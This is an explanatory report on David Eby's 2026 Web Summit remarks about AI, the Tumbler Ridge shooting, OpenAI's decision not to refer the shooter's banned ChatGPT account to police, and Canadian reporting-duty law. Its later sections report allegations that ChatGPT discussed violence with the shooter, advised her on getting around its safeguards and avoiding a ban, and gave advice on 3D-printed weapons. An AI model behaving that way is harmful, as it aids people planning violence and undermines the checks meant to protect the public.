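# David Eby's May 2026 Web Summit remarks on AI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

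## What did Eby say at Web Summit, and what was the setting?

On 12 May 2026 David Eby, then the premier of British Columbia (B.C.), told the Web Summit technology conference in Vancouver that he was a "huge optimist" about artificial intelligence (AI). He also said that the person who carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge had used ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, to plan the attack. He asked for a minimum threshold at which AI companies must report users to the police. He defended public money for AI firms and warned that their demand for electricity could overwhelm the province.

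The shooting took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in B.C.'s northeast. Eight victims and the shooter died. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a federal force, polices the town.

A premier leads a Canadian province's government, much as a governor leads an American state's. Eby is a lawyer who, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *David Eby*, entered the legislature in 2013 as the member for Vancouver-Point Grey and served as attorney general from 2017 to 2022. He became premier in 2022, when the B.C. New Democratic Party (NDP), a centre-left party, made him its leader without a contest. In 2024 the party kept power with a narrow majority.

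### The conference

Web Summit is a Dublin-based events company that runs large technology conferences in Lisbon, Rio de Janeiro, Doha and Hong Kong. Its North American conference, formerly called Collision, took place in Toronto from 2019. Look (2025) reported in *Web Summit descends on Vancouver* that the company had agreed to move the event to Vancouver, rename it and keep it there until at least 2027. The second Vancouver edition ran from 11 to 14 May 2026. Web Summit (2026) counted 768 investors and 20,235 attendees from more than 100 countries, with attendance up nearly 30% from the year before.

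Eby was close to being a host, because his government helped organise and fund the event. *ACTION REQUIRED* (Levitt, 2026), a memo from Vancouver's deputy city manager to the mayor and council, names Innovate BC, a provincial agency, as the lead organiser for 2026. It worked with the province's jobs ministry, the federal development agency PacifiCan and the local tourism and investment bodies. In Innovate BC's *Global Tech Returns to British Columbia for Web Summit Vancouver* (2026), the provincial government took credit for having "worked to bring Web Summit to Vancouver". Look put the combined contribution of the three levels of government at $14.8 million, including $6.6 million from the province. Levitt put the city's contribution at a single grant of $250,000 and about $400,000 in services over three years.

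The public return on that money is harder to determine. BetaKit's *Web Summit Vancouver opens with tech’s biggest question* gives an estimate of $93 million for the economic impact of the 2025 edition. That is exactly a third of the $279 million that Destination Vancouver, the tourism body, had forecast for all three years, so the figure may be the forecast divided by three rather than a measurement.

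The audience included several hundred investors, and Eby's government had helped to assemble it to attract investment. BCBusiness' *5 major takeaways from Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026) quotes him describing the conference as "part of what we're doing to expand our presence internationally". He placed it within Look West, his government's economic strategy, and mentioned that summer's football World Cup as another way of showing B.C. to foreign companies. A premier speaking there could be expected to sound optimistic about technology, but was less likely to bring up a mass shooting.

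National control of AI was already a theme when Eby spoke. BetaKit reported that federal AI minister Evan Solomon discussed it on the opening night with Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Earlier that day, Solomon and the telecommunications company Telus had announced three AI data centres for B.C.

### The date, the stage and the record

The main record of Eby's remarks is a report by Darryl Greer of The Canadian Press, which the Saskatoon radio station CKOM and many other outlets carried. Greer wrote that Eby spoke the day after the Telus announcement, which a photograph caption in Narcity's *AI takes centre stage at Vancouver Web Summit* (2026) dates to Monday 11 May, so Eby spoke on Tuesday 12 May.

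*Showcasing Burnaby's innovation economy at Web Summit* (Hurley, 2026), a letter to residents from the mayor of neighbouring Burnaby, seems to give a different account. It says Eby "kick-started the conference" on centre stage "on opening day". The conference opened on the Monday evening, but Daily Hive's preview, *Current and former Vancouver mayors kick off Web Summit next week* (2026), listed four other people for that evening's opening remarks, including B.C.'s finance minister, Brenda Bailey. BetaKit's report of the night does not mention the premier.

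The conflict arises from different ways of counting the days. The organiser treated Monday as a prelude and ran its main programme from Tuesday to Thursday. Web Summit's *Opening remarks* (2026) uses "Day Two" for the day that was to end with a party at the North Vancouver shipyards, which Levitt's timetable puts on Wednesday 13 May. Hurley's "opening day" is therefore Tuesday, which agrees with the news agency. Eby had almost certainly finished by noon, because CFJC Today's *B.C. premier tells crowd about AI optimism despite energy, safety concerns* (2026), a copy of the same agency report, is timestamped 12:11 p.m.

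The format of his appearance is less certain. Daily Hive had announced him for a panel about growing the province's technology sector, Hurley describes something like an opening address, and the agency report says he told "a crowd". A single conversation on the main stage would fit all three descriptions, as would a short speech followed by a panel. He does not appear to have spoken at the province's pavilion on the exhibition floor, since Innovate BC's *Bigger, Bolder, Better* (2026) names the politicians who gave addresses there and he is not among them.

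No transcript or separate recording of the session has turned up. Web Summit posts AI-written summaries of some talks, but none has been found for Eby's. Footage of the day's main stage, if it includes him, would settle several doubts about his wording. For now, the only sources for it are two journalists, Greer and BCBusiness' Mihika Agarwal, who quoted different passages and paraphrased the rest.

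### Tumbler Ridge and the police

Agarwal reports that Eby called B.C. "such an interesting jurisdiction when it comes to AI" because it stood at both the "extremely positive" and the "extremely negative" end of the technology, the negative end being the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Eby's most serious claim, that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, is reported only in paraphrase, and the two paraphrases differ. According to the agency report on CKOM, Eby said that the shooter used ChatGPT "to plan the shooting". According to BCBusiness, he alleged that the shooter used OpenAI's technology "while planning the attack", which could also mean that the shooter used it for something else during the days or weeks of planning. Eby's direct quotes don't settle which he meant, though he went on to mention people "using these tools to plan harm to others", which fits the CKOM version better.

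He then qualified the claim. Greer quotes him as saying, "We don't know all the content of the chats or so on." But he said the content was "sufficiently concerning" that OpenAI staff had "allegedly" pressed the company to alert the police, and that OpenAI then "made a decision not to involve law enforcement". He inferred that the chats were alarming because people who had read them wanted to involve the police. That is a fair inference about how serious the chats were, but it is weaker support for the claim that the shooter used them to plan the attack, since employees might want to call the police about a user who describes violence without planning any.

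On this basis, he made his one request for regulation. He said the province was calling "for a minimum threshold for reporting to law enforcement" when someone uses AI tools to plan harm to others. An AI company already has its own test, sometimes called a referral threshold, for deciding whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI had applied such a test to the Tumbler Ridge account and had not told the police. Under Eby's proposal, government would set a level of danger above which the company had to report. The company could still choose to report less dangerous cases. Neither journalist reports him saying how likely or imminent the harm would have to be, or what would happen to a company that failed to report it.

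In the agency's account, Eby then said that the province had seen the "human fallibility" of the technology but that he remained an optimist. Only "human fallibility" is a direct quotation, and the words "the technology" are Greer's. Eby may have meant that chatbots make mistakes as people do, but the phrase makes more sense as a remark about the people who run the systems, because it comes straight after a complaint about a decision inside OpenAI. His proposed reporting threshold also fits that reading, since it would govern what a company's staff do once they have noticed a dangerous user and would not change what the chatbot tells that user.

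### The case for optimism

As examples of AI's positive side, Eby cited the province's research, which he called "remarkable and incredible", and its companies. "We have 600 AI companies," he said, and BCBusiness paraphrased him as saying that roughly 75% of them were revenue-positive. Read literally, that means a company has some sales, a much lower bar than making a profit, especially in a young industry full of start-ups. Innovate BC later repeated both numbers but credited them to Eby, so its account doesn't independently confirm them. Neither publication explained what makes a firm an AI company. A review of the 2025 conference that Levitt attached to her memo counts 12,400 technology companies in B.C., of which Eby's 600 would be about one in twenty.

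Hurley remembers Eby citing two Burnaby companies as examples, and neither is primarily an AI company. STEMCELL Technologies is a biotechnology firm, and Ballard Power Systems makes hydrogen fuel cells. Eby was promoting the province's whole technology sector, with AI as its newest selling point.

Eby defended subsidies on the ground that companies can leave. According to Greer, he argued that money from Ottawa and the province helps firms grow without leaving B.C. To illustrate the competition, he acted out a phone call from a local firm: "We got a call from Alabama and they're offering us $100 million". The caller also mentioned tax credits and asked what B.C. had to offer. Greer quotes the passage directly, but Eby named no company and gave no date, so it is unclear whether he was describing one real offer or a typical one. The passage shows how he saw the province's bargaining position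 but doesn't establish what Alabama was prepared to pay.

In addition to subsidies, Eby wanted the province to help young companies find their first customers through partnerships and government purchasing, according to BCBusiness' paraphrase.

### Electricity and "sovereign" AI

Eby's remaining points concerned electricity. An AI data centre houses specialised computers that train and run AI models. The computers and their cooling equipment both use a great deal of electricity. Engineers describe a data centre's size by the rate at which it uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. According to the agency report, the three Telus centres would draw 150 MW by 2032.

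Most electricity in B.C. comes from BC Hydro, a provincially owned utility that relies mainly on hydroelectric dams. Eby called its public ownership a "huge advantage". According to Greer's paraphrase, he cited low energy costs and clean output, then warned that demand from the industry could be overwhelming because the rates are so low.

A public utility that keeps rates low for everyone cannot easily raise prices to reduce demand, as a private seller can, so it needs another way to choose among customers when too many want power. Eby's government had already opened a competitive process in January 2026, in which projects bid for 300 MW of power for AI and 100 MW for other data centres every two years.

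Eby also gave a reason to build AI capacity despite the warning. He said B.C. needed to work with the federal government on "sovereign AI capacity", which he considered a matter of national importance. BCBusiness quotes the phrase; the point about national importance is the news agency's paraphrase. Sovereign AI capacity means computing power for AI that is located in Canada and under Canadian control. An American company's data centre in Vancouver would meet only the first condition, because its owner would be subject to American law and could decide whom to serve. Political discussion often conflates the two conditions, and BCBusiness explains the policy only in terms of location, as keeping infrastructure, computing power and data "on domestic soil". The federal government was still working on the term more than six months later, when the business newsroom The Logic ran a headline on 30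 November 2026 announcing Ottawa's "clearest definition yet" of sovereign AI.

### What a premier could do about it

Eby's government had authority over only some of what he discussed. Canada's constitution gives the federal Parliament the power to make criminal law. It gives each province authority over property and civil rights, the administration of justice, and the management of electricity generation sites and facilities within its borders. British Columbia also owns BC Hydro, so Eby's cabinet could make the choices he described about electricity. Both levels of government can offer subsidies, and both were doing so.

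Ottawa and the provinces both have some authority over a threshold for reporting to police. Parliament could set one for the whole country. A province has some room to act through its powers over civil rights, and both levels have privacy laws that limit what a company may disclose about a customer without consent. But OpenAI serves all of Canada from abroad, and a B.C. rule would apply only within the province. Policing is also shared, since the RCMP is a federal force that works under contract as the provincial police in most of B.C. This helps explain why Eby, who could set the terms for a data centre's electricity, spoke of "calling for" a reporting threshold.

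### The election of October 2026

Less than six months after Web Summit, Eby lost a snap election that he had called for 24 October 2026, two years ahead of schedule. The Canadian Press' *B.C. election latest* (2026) reports that the B.C. Conservatives won a majority under their interim leader, Lorne Doerkson, and that Eby conceded at about 9:30 that evening and said he would resign as party leader, telling supporters, "It is time for new leadership within our party."

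Some of the policies Eby had described in May depended on him more than others. The province owns BC Hydro and its dams whoever governs, but the call for a reporting threshold was his cabinet's position, and the next cabinet was free to drop it. Doerkson had campaigned on other things. He promised on election night to "welcome capital back" to the province and to triple its production of liquefied natural gas by 2035. In its summary of the victory speech, Daily Hive's *Read their full speeches* (2026) lists the new leader's priorities as investment, natural gas, lower taxes, health care and public safety, and does not include AI.

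## How did the shooter use ChatGPT, and why did OpenAI not tell the police?

When Eby said in May 2026 that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, the public evidence did not show this. By then OpenAI had confirmed that it banned an account belonging to the shooter in June 2025 for violent activity and did not tell the police. It had also said that it found no credible and imminent planning in that account. Journalists have since described other, more damaging conversations without disclosing how they learned of them. If those descriptions are accurate, Eby was right, but no full log of the chats has become public.

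### The account and the attack

The shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, was 17 in June 2025 and had dropped out of school several years earlier. Over several days that month, she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of what happened next in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer her.

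The Journal also reported that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some of them saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. Accounts of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the dozen employees themselves chose not to call. That is probably a loose summary, because both The Decoder and the American magazine Mother Jones (2026) say the company's leaders decided. In one of the lawsuits, the province alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the decision.

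The attack came on 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban.

### How the public found out

On 11 February, the day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives met B.C. government officials for a previously arranged meeting. According to the province's account in meadowlakeNOW's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company did not mention its earlier concerns about the shooter. The next day, it asked the province how to reach the RCMP.

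This looks like concealment, but the people at the meeting may not have known that their company had once banned the shooter, because police named her only on 11 February. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know what time the meeting took place and what time OpenAI matched her name to the account.

The Canadian Press (2026) cited the Journal's report on 20 February in a story on the RCMP's confirmation that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the attack. In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Eby called such reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence that AI and social media companies held. His language that month was more guarded than at Web Summit. Mother Jones quotes him as saying that "from the outside" OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the deaths, that he was angry, and that he was "trying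 hard not to rush to judgment".

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that its representatives had brought no "substantial new safety measures", though they promised to return with concrete proposals (Lethbridge News Now, 2026). O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In early March, Altman agreed to talks with Solomon and then with Eby, according to Global News.

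Altman's public apology came a month after he had promised it to Eby, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. His letter to the community was dated 23 April, and the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published it in full. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account (Newton, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). He promised to work with all levels of government to prevent this from happening again. Eby replied on X that the apology was necessary but "grossly insufficient" for the harm to the town's families.

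Altman apologized because the company had not told the police. He did not say that ChatGPT had helped the shooter, and in the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not describe what she had written. When Eby spoke at Web Summit less than three weeks later, OpenAI had therefore accepted only half of his complaint, the failure to call the police.

### Was it planning?

A person might use a chatbot to describe violent fantasies, look for information useful in an attack, or work out when and where to carry one out. Describing fantasies alone would not ordinarily count as planning.

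The firmest evidence is what OpenAI has admitted, because the company had little to gain from admitting it. It has confirmed the automated flag, the human review, the ban, the decision not to refer the case to police and the second account. It also told reporters that it had considered alerting Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news report that a Maryland state agency reposted. These admissions do not include what the shooter typed.

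O'Leary described the chats once, and her description is evidence against Eby's claim. She wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. But that would still be true if reviewers had seen planning that they judged far-fetched or distant. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in describing the chats in terms that matched its decision.

The police have confirmed less. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the B.C. RCMP said in February that investigators were reviewing the shooter's devices, social media and online activities, and that OpenAI had contacted police after the attack. He did not say what the chats contained. The inquest that B.C.'s chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered in March may provide a fuller official account. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) lists the role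 of AI among the inquest's subjects. A coroner's inquest in B.C. is a public hearing at which a jury establishes facts and may recommend changes but does not find anyone legally at fault.

The Journal relied on its own sources, and OpenAI later confirmed the main sequence of events. The reporting supports the claims that the shooter described gun violence at length and that some OpenAI employees thought she might mean it, but it doesn't establish that she was preparing a particular attack in June 2025.

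Families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to the website of Edelson, a law firm representing them. Their main argument is that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the shooter's account. They could win that argument without showing that ChatGPT helped with the attack, because it depends on what the company knew. The province's own lawsuit, also filed in September, however, alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the shooting. Eby's government thus turned his Web Summit remark into a formal claim, which it would have to prove.

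Most of the published support for that claim dates from late September 2026, when Mother Jones ran a long article on what it described as conversations between the shooter and ChatGPT. The magazine reported that the chatbot discussed violence with her vividly and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If that is accurate, the exchanges would be difficult to describe as idle fantasy. But as The Canadian Press pointed out in *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the magazine did not disclose its sources.

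Officials took the article seriously but did not confirm its claims. B.C.'s attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was shocked (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and the journalist who wrote it was still waiting for the company's answers (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). The Tyee, a B.C. news site, published the allegations on 3 November (Follman, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, 2026). Three weeks later, Joveski covered another media report, which alleged that the shooter got weapons-related advice from ChatGPT and had violent conversations with it in the months before the attack (*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making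 3D-printed weapons*, 2026).

These accounts are specific enough to suggest that somebody has seen the chats or a detailed description of them. But without knowing where the material came from, readers can't tell whether it is complete or what the shooter asked to get a given answer. Mother Jones has disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the allegations. The lawsuit is a reason to want to see the original logs, but it isn't evidence that the magazine got the story wrong.

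When Eby spoke, outsiders had no official record to support the claim that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The evidence was stronger for two other attacks, which Mother Jones had described in April, because outsiders could trace the claim to official records. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the television station WCTV obtained the suspect's ChatGPT conversations from a prosecutor's office, compared their times with the police timeline, and found that he had consulted the chatbot minutes before he opened fire. In Finland, court documents recorded that a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare.

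Evidence that a shooter used a chatbot in planning would not show that the chatbot caused the attack. One specialist in threat assessment, which involves judging whether a person who shows signs of violence is likely to act and how to intervene, told Mother Jones that such cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter's motives usually have several sources. Others the magazine interviewed thought chatbots could speed up violent thinking. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, used the term "facilitated fixation" for a pattern in which a vulnerable person looks for validation and finds practical help in the same conversation. She was speaking about cases in general, and the details of the Tumbler Ridge chats were unclear at the time.

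### The second account

O'Leary disclosed in her February letter that the shooter had another ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI banned. She wrote that OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who come back, but that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

News reports generally treat the account as opened after the ban. That is the natural reading of O'Leary's letter, which mentions the account while discussing people who return after a ban, but O'Leary did not say when the shooter opened it, how long she had used it, or for what. Global News reported that OpenAI had linked the account to the shooter's name. If the shooter had registered under her own name, it is hard to see why the system missed her. The report may mean only that the company's investigators later traced the account to her.

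In April, Mother Jones still regarded the use of the second account as unknown. The September allegations partly fill this gap. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) mentions alleged advice on avoiding "another" ban, which makes sense only if the conversation took place after the first ban. Joveski's reference to the months before the shooting also suggests a date later than June 2025. A threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that it was common for people to "work around an account ban and keep going". The shooter therefore probably kept using ChatGPT after June, though what she used it for is still only alleged.

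OpenAI noticed the danger on the banned account and decided not to report it, but it seems not to have noticed the user at all on the other account. If the planning took place on that other account, reporting the banned one in June might still have prevented the attack by alerting the police early. A legal duty to report would not have applied to the later chats, though, because a company can report only what it has detected. Eby's proposed threshold would need to come with better detection to cover a user who returns under a new account.

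### The messages on Discord

On 6 October 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington unsealed a criminal complaint against James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, just south of the B.C. border. It charges him with conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. Investigators allege that Bryant gave the shooter advice and money, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged over alleged role in Tumbler Ridge attack* (2026).

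Prosecutors say that Bryant and the shooter met online in 2023 and discussed preparations for the attack in private messages on Discord from November 2025 until the day it happened. Shen (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms*, reported that the messages covered how and where to carry out the attack. Bryant allegedly tried at one point to talk the shooter out of it, but did not contact the police and agreed minutes beforehand to handle a livestream.

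A grand jury indicted Bryant on 14 October. The indictment means there is probable cause to pursue the case, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). That standard is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction, and the claims against Bryant remain allegations.

If the allegations are true, the shooter did much of her planning with another person, on a platform unrelated to OpenAI. Eby's remark in May, which mentioned only ChatGPT, would then be incomplete. He could not have known about the complaint at the time, and the RCMP had said the day after the shooting that they believed the shooter acted alone.

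The Discord discussions described in the complaint began about five months after OpenAI banned the account. Prosecutors allege that on 6 January 2026 the shooter asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her former school instead of a shopping mall. If she was still choosing a target in January, the June chats cannot have contained a finished plan for the attack that took place. They might have been an early stage of it, or violent fantasies that later became a plan. This timeline is equally consistent with OpenAI's statement that it saw no imminent planning and with the view of the employees who took the chats as an early warning.

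The complaint does not rule out that ChatGPT played a role in the final months. Prosecutors have to prove an agreement between Bryant and the shooter, and the shooter's conversations with a chatbot would add little to that. Press reports date the later ChatGPT conversations to a period that overlaps with the Discord messages, so the shooter may have been using both services.

Eby, by then campaigning for re-election, responded that social media and other companies must also be accountable for reporting conversations about causing harm. OpenAI's employees had read the June chats and argued about them, but the reporting on the complaint gives no indication that Discord staff had read the messages before the attack.

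### Why OpenAI did not call

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company's threshold for referring a case to police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A case had to meet every part of that test. It would exclude a novelist who described serious harm but posed no credible risk, as well as someone with a real grievance who posed a credible risk but was not about to act.

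OpenAI has not published definitions of "credible" or "imminent". O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had since made its criteria more flexible for users who do not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of violence, which implies that reviewers had previously given those details considerable weight. A user who wrote about shootings for several days but named no place or date could have lost her account for breaking the rules without being referred to the police.

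OpenAI was correct that the attack was not imminent, since it was eight months away. But while a test that requires imminence suits an emergency, where officers must reach someone that night, it works poorly for a person who is slowly becoming dangerous, when an early report would give police and health workers the most time to act. The reviewers may therefore have applied the rule as OpenAI intended and still reached a bad result.

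OpenAI's policy on self-harm may also have been a weakness. In August 2025, two months after the ban, the company wrote in a summary later quoted by Mother Jones that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings, as the magazine noted, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a history of them. A policy that treats danger to oneself separately from danger to others can split up one person's warning signs. No public evidence shows that this happened in June.

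Some employees thought the chats pointed to real-world violence, but little else is known about their argument for calling the police. Whether or not they argued this too, a referral would have let the police combine the chats with what they already knew about the shooter. OpenAI knew little about her beyond the chats, which the RCMP could not see. The RCMP had dealt with her at home, including after she started a fire there in 2023, and had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them. Threat assessors told Mother Jones that many past shootings involved a similar failure, in which several people each had some of the relevant information and did not share it.

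OpenAI's main considerations were privacy and the harm a mistaken report can do. The company told the Journal that unnecessary police involvement could distress individuals and their families. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police do not always respond well to reports. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), a newspaper essay by a Canadian law professor, favoured more openness from AI companies over more reports to the police.

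The objection about false alarms is serious because ChatGPT is used so heavily. OpenAI says ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion queries a day. A detection system that wrongly flagged one query in a million would produce more than 2,500 false alarms daily, far too many to pass to police without careful review.

The objection is much weaker for this account. The automated filter had already passed it to human reviewers, and about a dozen employees had found it serious enough to debate. Few flagged accounts presumably get that far, so reporting those that do would not have overwhelmed the police. A report would have taken away some of the user's privacy and might have led to an unwelcome police visit, but that seems justified given what the employees had seen. OpenAI has in effect come to agree, since O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered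 the account today.

Two anonymous sources disagreed about the company's motives. One, in Canadian law enforcement, told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with a dangerous customer. The other, with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, said that its safety leaders took preventing harm very seriously. The ban, made without a referral to the police, closed the one account through which OpenAI was watching the user, and the system that should have detected her return failed to do so.

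No one can say whether a call from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. The police had known about the shooter for years and had not been able to stop her. They might have assessed the June chats and taken no action, or they might have looked again at the household's access to guns.

### What OpenAI has changed

Some of the changes came before the public learned about the June account. O'Leary wrote in February that "several months ago" OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on its criteria for referrals. These experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI has since described its approach in *Our commitment to community safety*, a policy page of 28 April 2026 whose wording differs from the August 2025 summary in several places.

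| | August 2025 summary | April 2026 policy page |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a referral | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| If a case meets the test | OpenAI "may refer it" | "we notify law enforcement" |
| Target, means and timing | No mention | A user need not discuss them explicitly |
| Who assesses the case | A small team with training in the usage policies | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation of serious cases against structured criteria, with outside expertise on hard ones |

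The change from "may refer" to "notify" is the clearest tightening. OpenAI now says it refers cases that meet the test, whereas before it said only that it might. The new wording also drops "serious physical", which on paper broadens the kinds of harm that count. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps both of the conditions that mattered in June 2025, credibility and imminence. The biggest change is in the evidence that can satisfy them, since a reviewer may now find an imminent risk even if the user has not named a victim or a date.

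Outsiders can't easily tell how large that change is. OpenAI has given one example, the June account, which it says would now lead to a referral. But it reached that conclusion after the shooting, when the outcome was known. A better check would be to apply the new criteria to other old cases. Solomon asked for something similar in March, when he told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

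His request exposed a gap in the reform. O'Leary's assurance concerned an account that OpenAI might discover today. If the company had already loosened its criteria before 10 February, as "several months ago" suggests, the new rules would not have helped with an account it had reviewed and closed under the old ones unless someone had reopened the file.

O'Leary also made a set of promises in February:

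- OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, so that a referral reaches the right officers quickly.
- It would improve its system for detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region.
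- The company would work with the Canadian government and experts on its referral criteria, including on transparency about its reports to the police.

The April page covers part of this list. OpenAI says that after banning a user, it may close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It also says it has made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. That could matter in a case like this one, where the shooter wrote over several days. The page does not give the number of referrals OpenAI makes, in Canada or elsewhere, or the share that police found useful. Without these figures, governments and users cannot judge whether the company now reports too little or too much.

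OpenAI has also added or announced ways to involve people other than the police. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and be notified if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both features require the user or a parent to cooperate, and OpenAI describes them mainly as help for people in distress. The parental controls would not have covered a 17-year-old who had never linked her account to a parent's.

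Business accounts may be harder to monitor. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans. OpenAI largely restricts its own access to conversations on these plans, although it reserves the right to monitor them for safety. An AI specialist familiar with the company's safety work told Mother Jones that such accounts were often "a total blind spot", and a threat assessor said most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had recently handled involved a risk of violence in corporate workplaces. The April policy page does not mention business accounts.

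## What would a minimum reporting threshold require, and has one been adopted?

Neither Ottawa nor British Columbia had adopted a minimum reporting threshold by 5 December 2026. The federal government's online safety bill, C-34, was still before a House of Commons committee. It would require large chatbot companies to disclose any process they have for deciding whether to call the police, but it would not require them to call.

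Eby's proposal, as CKOM reported it, ran to one sentence. Anyone drafting a law would have to supply nearly everything else.

### The nearest Canadian rules

Canadian criminal law does not generally punish people for failing to report a crime that someone else is planning, though treason is an exception. Several narrower rules deal with the conflict between confidentiality and safety.

The best-known threshold comes from *Smith v. Jones*, a Vancouver case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1999. A man charged with aggravated sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers. Lawyer-client privilege, the strongest form of confidentiality in Canadian law, covered the conversation. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to disclose it, and the Supreme Court agreed. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person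 or group, a risk of death or serious bodily harm, and imminent danger.

The Court read "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. A threat has to create a sense of urgency, but the urgency can concern a time well in the future, and a sufficiently clear and serious threat needs no date. If lawyer-client privilege can be set aside on those terms, a customer's confidentiality with a chatbot company surely can be too. But the Court was deciding whether the psychiatrist could speak, and did not create a general duty to do so. Under the professional code for B.C. lawyers, a lawyer likewise "may" disclose an imminent risk of death or serious harm.

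Privacy law also permits disclosure without requiring it. The federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, says a company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. Another clause lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone is about to commit. B.C.'s own privacy law similarly permits disclosure in "compelling circumstances" that affect health or safety.

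These permissions would probably have protected OpenAI if it had called the police in June 2025, but a cautious company lawyer could have doubted that they would. The managers did not think the danger was imminent, so OpenAI could not comfortably have relied on an emergency clause. A reporting duty would remove the doubt, because the federal statute also allows any disclosure that another law requires.

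The rule on child sexual abuse material does compel internet companies to report. Parliament passed it in 2011 and has since changed its title. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a blog post that reproduces much of the bill's text, shows that the title now refers to "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". If a company has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using its service to commit an offence involving such material, it must notify the police as soon as feasible. It does not have to search for such material, and nobody can sue it over a report made in good faith. The 2011 text set a company's maximum fine at $10,000 for a first offence and $100,000 for a third.

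That law is the obvious template for Eby's proposal, but it covers material that is itself illegal and that a trained reviewer can usually recognise. A conversation about violence is usually legal, and the reviewer has to predict what its author will do.

### What a drafter would have to decide

The law would first need to define the companies it covers. Bill C-34 offers one definition, summarised in arcanistzed's Substack post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*: an AI system on a publicly accessible website or app that converses in ordinary language, can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and gives answers that are not fully scripted. That describes ChatGPT, but arcanistzed points out that it does not clearly cover AI toys and other devices. It may also miss the corporate accounts that OpenAI monitors less closely, depending on how a court reads "publicly accessible".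 The bill would apply only to services above a certain number of users, which the government has yet to set, according to the law firm Torys' bulletin *Bill C-34* (2026).

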